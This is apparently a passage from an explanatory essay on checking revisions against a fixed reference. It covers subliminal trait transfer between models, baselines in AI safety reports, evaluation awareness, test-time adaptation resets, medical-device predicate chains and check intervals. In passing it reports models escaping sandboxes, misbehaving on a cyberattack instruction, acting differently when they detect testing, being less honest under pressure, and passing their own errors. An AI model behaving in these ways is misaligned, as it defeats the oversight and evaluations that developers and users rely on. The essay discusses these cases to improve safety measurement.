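Yudkowsky's worry about unnoticed differences may have a counterpart in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists alone. The lists never mentioned cats, but some students came to name the cat as their favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with the small open model Qwen2.5 7B.

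The teacher and student in these experiments share a common base model, and a short calculation suggests why that matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the base by a small amount $\delta$. On any set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output depends on each weight. If a student starts at the base and trains to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is

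$$\eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying this by $\delta$ gives $\eta \|J\delta\|^2$, which can't be negative. A small first step therefore never takes the student's weights further from the teacher's, and usually brings them closer, whatever the inputs are about. With a different base, the student has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a language model.

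The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's weights. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the cause of the GPT results harder to establish.

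A developer who trains a successor on a predecessor's output may not detect a change in the successor by reading the training data. A search for mentions of cats would find nothing in the number lists. The developer is more likely to detect the change by comparing the successor's behaviour with the base model's on questions unrelated to the training task.

### How the baseline changes a safety report

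When developers release a model, they usually report how it compares with earlier ones. For example, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes, which are enclosed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. How much a reader can conclude from this depends on which earlier model it was compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model escapes in 4% of test scenarios, the model just before it in 5% and a much older one in 40%. The improvement is then one percentage point over the previous model but 36 points over the older one.

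| New model compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| The much older model | 90% lower |
| The model just before it | 20% lower |
| A fixed limit of 1% | Four times the limit |

The new model clearly improves on the much older one. If each model faced 1,000 scenarios, its difference from the model just before it could easily be due to chance, because luck alone can produce a gap of about 1.8 percentage points. A test would need nearly 7,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of one point. Neither comparison shows whether a 4% escape rate is acceptable. In 100 independent situations like those in the test, the new model would have a 98% chance of escaping at least once, though such situations should be far rarer in ordinary use.

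Claims about the same model can also use different baselines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) compares the new models' speed with that of the 5.1 versions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. To judge whether safety has kept pace with ability, a reader needs both compared with the same earlier model.

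Small declines between releases are easy to accept individually but can add up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its overall performance on the standard safeguard tests as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. Its rate of harmless responses to single requests was slightly lower, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, a difference that an overall average could have hidden. If a model handles 99% of harmful requests safely and each successor does 0.3 percentage points worse, the tenth successor handles 96% safely and gives four times as many harmful answers as the original, even though each model could truthfully be called comparable to the one before.

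In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about tests for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's next threshold but wants to know what number would have counted as crossing it. Without such a number, each increase can be accepted because it is modest, even as the increases add up.

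### Fixed tests and published standards

A fixed test gives every generation the same task, so developers can compare the newest model with the first. After an earlier model, Mythos 5, misbehaved when instructed to carry out a cyberattack, Anthropic simulated the scenario and ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through it. A test like this can show whether an old fault has returned. It can't reveal new kinds of fault, and its results are harder to interpret if newer models are better at recognising tests.

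In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own audits. Anthropic's judge model found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed behaviour, or in which direction. Part of any improvement on a fixed test could therefore come from the model recognising the test better.

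A published standard helps because it doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should act, calls for the same behaviour whether or not the model thinks someone is testing it. Under that standard, the difference between tested and untested behaviour should ideally be zero, so a new model could have a smaller difference than the last one and still fall short. Standards are less precise than tests, though, and someone has to decide how to measure a phrase like "behaving consistently".

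Some reports give both a model's level of risk and the direction of change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A comparison is less useful when the reference group is loosely defined. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than "recent Claude models", a group that changes with every release.

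Experience with earlier models can also support a claim about a new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this experience as one of four arguments that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The others draw on deliberately adversarial training experiments, the particular training processes, and direct assessment of the models. The report also cautions that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A good record across several generations would be a poor guide to the first model after such a change.

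The fixed limits can also change. The same report lists updated risk thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing it with the previous report has to check whether a model's rating changed because of the model or the threshold.

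## When and how to replace the reference

Sooner or later someone will want to replace the reference with a later version. When they do, any unnoticed drift in that version becomes part of the new reference, and later checks can't find it. If the hospital team had made version 10 of its plan the reference, no later comparison would have shown that the phone calls were missing.

### Objections to a fixed reference

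The original may contain errors. Suppose the hospital's first plan put the cost per patient at €80 when it was really €90. If a model corrects the figure, a check against the original flags the correction as drift. A reviewer can approve the correction and log it, but only if they realise that the original was wrong. Otherwise, they may put the error back.

Requirements also change, and a log of authorised changes is enough to handle this until it gets too long to use. With sixty entries, some of which cancel others, a reviewer has to work out what the plan should now contain before checking whether it does. A log also misses changes nobody on the team decided on. If a new privacy law bans the planned text messages, a plan can match the original and the log and still be illegal.

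A strict check can reject good changes, as ConserveEdit did when it left pictures unedited. A reviewer can loosen the limit for a particular change, but this is harder when the improvement affects the whole document. If a model reorganises a report by region instead of by date, nearly every paragraph moves, and a reviewer who approves the reorganisation as a whole could miss that a paragraph has disappeared.

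Old tests can stop being informative. If two models score 99% and 99.5% on a test with 200 questions, they differ by one question. Developers can keep the old test to catch lost abilities and add a harder one, but this works only if they know what the old test fails to measure.

These are good reasons to update the reference sometimes, but they don't show that the latest version should automatically replace it. Work on video tracking, adaptive image classifiers and medical devices provides evidence on options between never updating the reference and always using the latest version.

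### Tracking an object through a video

A simple tracking program cuts a small picture of an object, called a template, from the first frame of a video. In each later frame, it looks for the region that best matches the template. As the object turns or the light changes, the template goes out of date. Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2004), in *The Template Update Problem*, proposed a way to update it without losing the object. In an earlier conference version, Matthews and colleagues compared three strategies on a 972-frame video of a car:

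| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the first template | Lost the car after frame 312 |
| Replace the template in every frame | Drifted off the car by about frame 200 |
| Replace it, but realign it with the first | Followed the car to the end |

Replacing the template in every frame fails because each match is slightly off. The program cuts the next template from that position, so the errors add up.

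The third strategy corrects the position before cutting a new template. The program matches frame $n$ with the current template, which gives a position $p_n$. Starting from there, it matches the same frame with the first template, which gives a corrected position $p_n^*$. It cuts a new template at $p_n^*$ only if

$$\| p_n^* - p_n \| \le \epsilon$$

If the two positions are more than $\epsilon$ apart, something has probably gone wrong, so the program keeps its current template for the next frame.

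The first and third strategies both end by matching the frame with the first template, but only the third kept track of the car. The program searches by moving in small steps towards a better match, and it can get stuck in the wrong place. The third strategy starts with the current template, which looks more like the car in the latest frame and so brings the search close enough for the first template to work. With a perfect search, the two strategies would give the same result.

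To test this, Matthews and colleagues shifted the starting position at random, 50 times per frame. The program found the car far more often with the third strategy than with the first template alone. They show only one car video, though they describe its results as typical. Updating also helped on a 947-frame video of a driver's face.

The method still depends on the first template matching something. If the car turned until only its back was visible, the realignment could fail in every frame and the template would stop updating. Someone would then have to choose a new first template.

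### Returning an adapting model to its starting weights

Some image classifiers keep adjusting their weights while in use to cope with conditions such as fog or a dusty camera. They have no correct answers to learn from, so they train on their own predictions. This can reinforce their mistakes until they give the same few answers to almost every picture.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tried a very simple remedy, which was to return the model to its starting weights every 1,000 updates. This is the opposite of a reference reset in reward training. They tested it on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of visual damage gradually gave way to another. ETA, EATA and RDumb in the table share the same basic way of adapting:

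| Method | Easy streams | Medium streams | Hard streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Continuous adaptation (ETA) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| The same, with a penalty on distance from the starting weights (EATA) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| The same, with regular returns to the starting weights (RDumb) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium and hard streams, continuous adaptation ended up worse than no adaptation. This had not shown up on an older test a tenth as long, where ETA scored 43.8% and the model that didn't adapt scored 18.0%.

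Returning to the start sacrificed little accuracy because the model adapted so quickly. In trials on separate types of damage, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The interval between returns mattered little as long as it wasn't too short. On the images Press and colleagues used to choose the interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a return every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

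Later work has improved on the fixed schedule. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) point out in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that a schedule can reset the model too early or too late, and that a full reset discards useful learning. Their method, ASR, measures how heavily the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes. When this concentration rises above its running average, ASR resets part of the model, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage tends to begin. It resets more layers when the concentration is further above the average.

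On the hard streams, another adaptation method, ROID, had an accuracy of 12.5% with no resets, 15.4% with RDumb's schedule and 22.2% with ASR. ASR's settings were chosen on a small part of those streams, which may have helped it there, but it also beat RDumb's schedule on the easy and medium ones. The timing and the partial resets both mattered. In a separate comparison on the hard streams, ASR's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.2% with a fixed schedule and to 16.0% when it reset every layer each time.

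In one of their tests, Lim and colleagues made the trigger more sensitive. The model reset more often on false alarms after brief spikes, yet its accuracy improved. This may not apply to documents or code, where going back to an early version would discard work that people have approved. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also used warning signs, including KL divergence, and gained two to three percentage points over RDumb on the medium streams.

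Other methods keep two copies of the model: a student that adapts to the new pictures, and a teacher that supplies the predictions the student learns from. The teacher is usually updated by blending in the student's weights, like the reference in TR-DPO, but each update typically mixes in only 0.1%. At that rate, the starting weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) compared this with a teacher that never changes. They ran four methods on long streams from five collections of images, with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 tests with an updated teacher, but in only three with a fixed one.

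The fixed teacher did limit some good models. CoTTA, one of the four methods, scored 52.8% with its moving teacher on a set of damaged pictures repeated 20 times, but only 35.4% with a fixed one. With the moving teacher, however, the adapted model got more and more of the pictures wrong that the starting model had classified correctly. Sójka and colleagues extended a similar run to 100 repetitions, using a teacher that moved even more slowly. Its accuracy was higher than the fixed teacher's after 20 repetitions but later fell well below it. The better choice can therefore depend on how long the model will run, which its developers may not know.

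RDumb remained competitive in these tests. It averaged 53.3% with batches of 64 pictures, ahead of the best fixed-teacher method at 50.4%, but was behind with batches of ten, at 46.2% against 48.8%. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reported that its method, PeTTA, beat RDumb at every reset frequency tried, but the paper added the resets to a different base method. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, RDumb was almost seven points ahead of PeTTA with the larger batches and level with it on the smaller ones.

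### Chains of medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as its *predicate*. The new device can then serve as the predicate for another. Each comparison is a step check, and after several steps the latest device can be very different from the first. Critics call this *predicate creep*.

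*Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. In 2008, the FDA cleared a test that helps identify where a tumour began. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 test for illegal drugs. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) notes that such chains can quickly make it hard to work out how a device's equivalence was established.

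A chain can also pass on faults. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that substantial equivalence shows only that a device adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous or ineffective, the new device may be too. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, were 6.4 times as likely to have one as matched devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The study was observational, so some of the difference may reflect riskier types of device rather than inherited faults.

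A related study, reported by MedTech Dive, found fewer recalls among new devices that cited older predicates. One possible reason is that people have had more time to find the faults in older devices.

AI devices go through the same process. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied all 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 went through 510(k), and their predicates had typically been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain could gain four or five links in a decade. About a third of the predicates didn't use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found three AI devices for intensive care whose predicates were meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

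The FDA uses a stricter comparison when a manufacturer changes its own device. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) says the manufacturer should compare every modified version with the "original device", which is normally the most recently cleared version. Small changes need only documentation. Once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance, and the newly cleared version becomes the reference. The guidance is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding regulation.

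Under the guidance, a software fix that only restores the device to its cleared specification probably doesn't need a new application. If the specification itself was incomplete or ambiguous and correcting it means changing the code, the manufacturer has to assess the fix like any other change.

AI software may need frequent updates, so manufacturers can now ask for advance approval of a plan for changing it. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Changes covered by the plan don't need separate applications. In 2024, only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied had such a plan.

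Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes can serve as a predicate for another device, so a manufacturer can improve its software several times without changing the reference for other devices.

### A procedure for replacing the reference

The hospital team should consider a new reference when one of these things happens:

- The log has become too long for a reviewer to use reliably.
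- The purpose or limits of the work have changed so much that most of the original no longer applies.
- The check keeps rejecting versions that the people in charge consider correct.
- Someone finds a serious error in the original that affects many later entries in the log.

A preference for the latest version isn't enough, because people can prefer a text that has lost its meaning, as they did with the politer arguments in Ziegenbein and colleagues' study. Suppose the team has restored the phone calls, the funder has raised the limit to €45,000, and the log now has sixty entries. The team could then replace the reference as follows:

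1. **Freeze a candidate.** Save one exact version and stop editing it. Write down why the old reference no longer works.
2. **Test it against the old reference.** Compare it with the old reference and the log, and run all the old tests. Someone must explain every remaining difference and every failed test, then approve it or have it fixed. If the candidate changes after this, test it again.
3. **Get approval from someone entitled to give it.** The AI system that made the edits may suggest a replacement but must not approve it, because models can pass their own mistakes, as they did in Kruthof's checklists. The approver also needs authority over the content, which the paralegal in the contract example didn't have.
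4. **Record the decision.** Keep the date, the reason, the approver's name, exact copies of both references, the differences accepted, and any tests dropped or changed.
5. **Keep the first version.** Store it, the old log and every later reference where the AI can't edit them.

The first version is still useful after the team stops checking against it every day. If someone later finds that a safeguard is missing, the saved versions show when it disappeared and whether anyone approved the loss. They also show how much has changed in total, which matters because every replacement loosens the limit on drift. If unauthorised changes may never exceed a distance $e$ from the current reference, then after $r$ replacements the total distance from the original can be as large as

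$$(r + 1)\,e$$

With a limit of 2% and four replacements, the text could change by up to 10% from the first version. The team could set a second limit on this total, such as 5%, and do a full review whenever the text exceeds it.

### How often to run a cumulative check

A full comparison takes time, but an error takes longer to fix as later revisions build on it. Let $c$ be the time one check takes, $p$ the probability that a revision introduces an error, and $w$ the extra rework time for each later revision built on that error.

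If the team checks every $k$ revisions, checking costs $c/k$ per revision. An error right after a check affects almost $k$ later revisions before the next check, and an error just before a check affects none. The average is about $k/2$, so the total cost per revision is roughly

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{pwk}{2}$$

The derivative with respect to $k$ is $-c/k^2 + pw/2$. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest interval:

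$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{pw}}$$

Suppose a check takes 30 minutes, 5% of revisions introduce an error, and each later revision adds six minutes of rework. Then $k = \sqrt{60/0.3}$, or about 14.

| Revisions between checks | Checking, minutes per revision | Rework, minutes per revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.2 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
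| 50 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

A rough estimate is usually good enough, because an interval twice or half the best one raises the total by only 25%. The error rate of 5% is realistic for some coding work, since Cuadron and Gupta found that 3% to 6% of requests introduced a new failure. Rates of 3% and 6% give intervals of about 18 and 13 revisions. A quick automatic check should run much more often. If it takes one minute, the best interval is two or three revisions.

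The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every revision, that each check finds all of them, and that rework grows steadily with the number of later revisions. It also assumes that a check costs the same however many changes have built up, and that an error does no harm except to cause rework. Real jobs can break each of these assumptions:

- **Checks miss errors.** If each check finds only half of the errors present, an error affects about $1.5k$ later revisions on average instead of $0.5k$. The best interval falls from 14 to about eight. If reviewers miss the same error every time, checking more often won't help, and they need a different kind of check.
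- **Longer gaps take longer to review.** If only 15 of the 30 minutes are a fixed cost and the rest grows in proportion to the number of revisions, only the fixed part affects the best interval, which becomes ten.
- **Errors cause more errors.** In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Opus 5.5 did much worse on the next request once three or more earlier ones had failed. Rework can then grow faster than the formula assumes, so checks should be more frequent.
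- **People use the versions between checks.** If an undetected error also does an hour's worth of damage for every revision that it remains in use, $w$ rises from six minutes to 66 and the best interval falls to about four.

A large deletion also deserves its own check, as does the first request of a new kind, because in Laban and colleagues' experiments, repeating the same edits did much less damage than making varied ones. The hospital team should also run a full check before it sends the plan to the funder or enrols a patient, even if it ran one recently, because it may not be able to undo the harm from an error.
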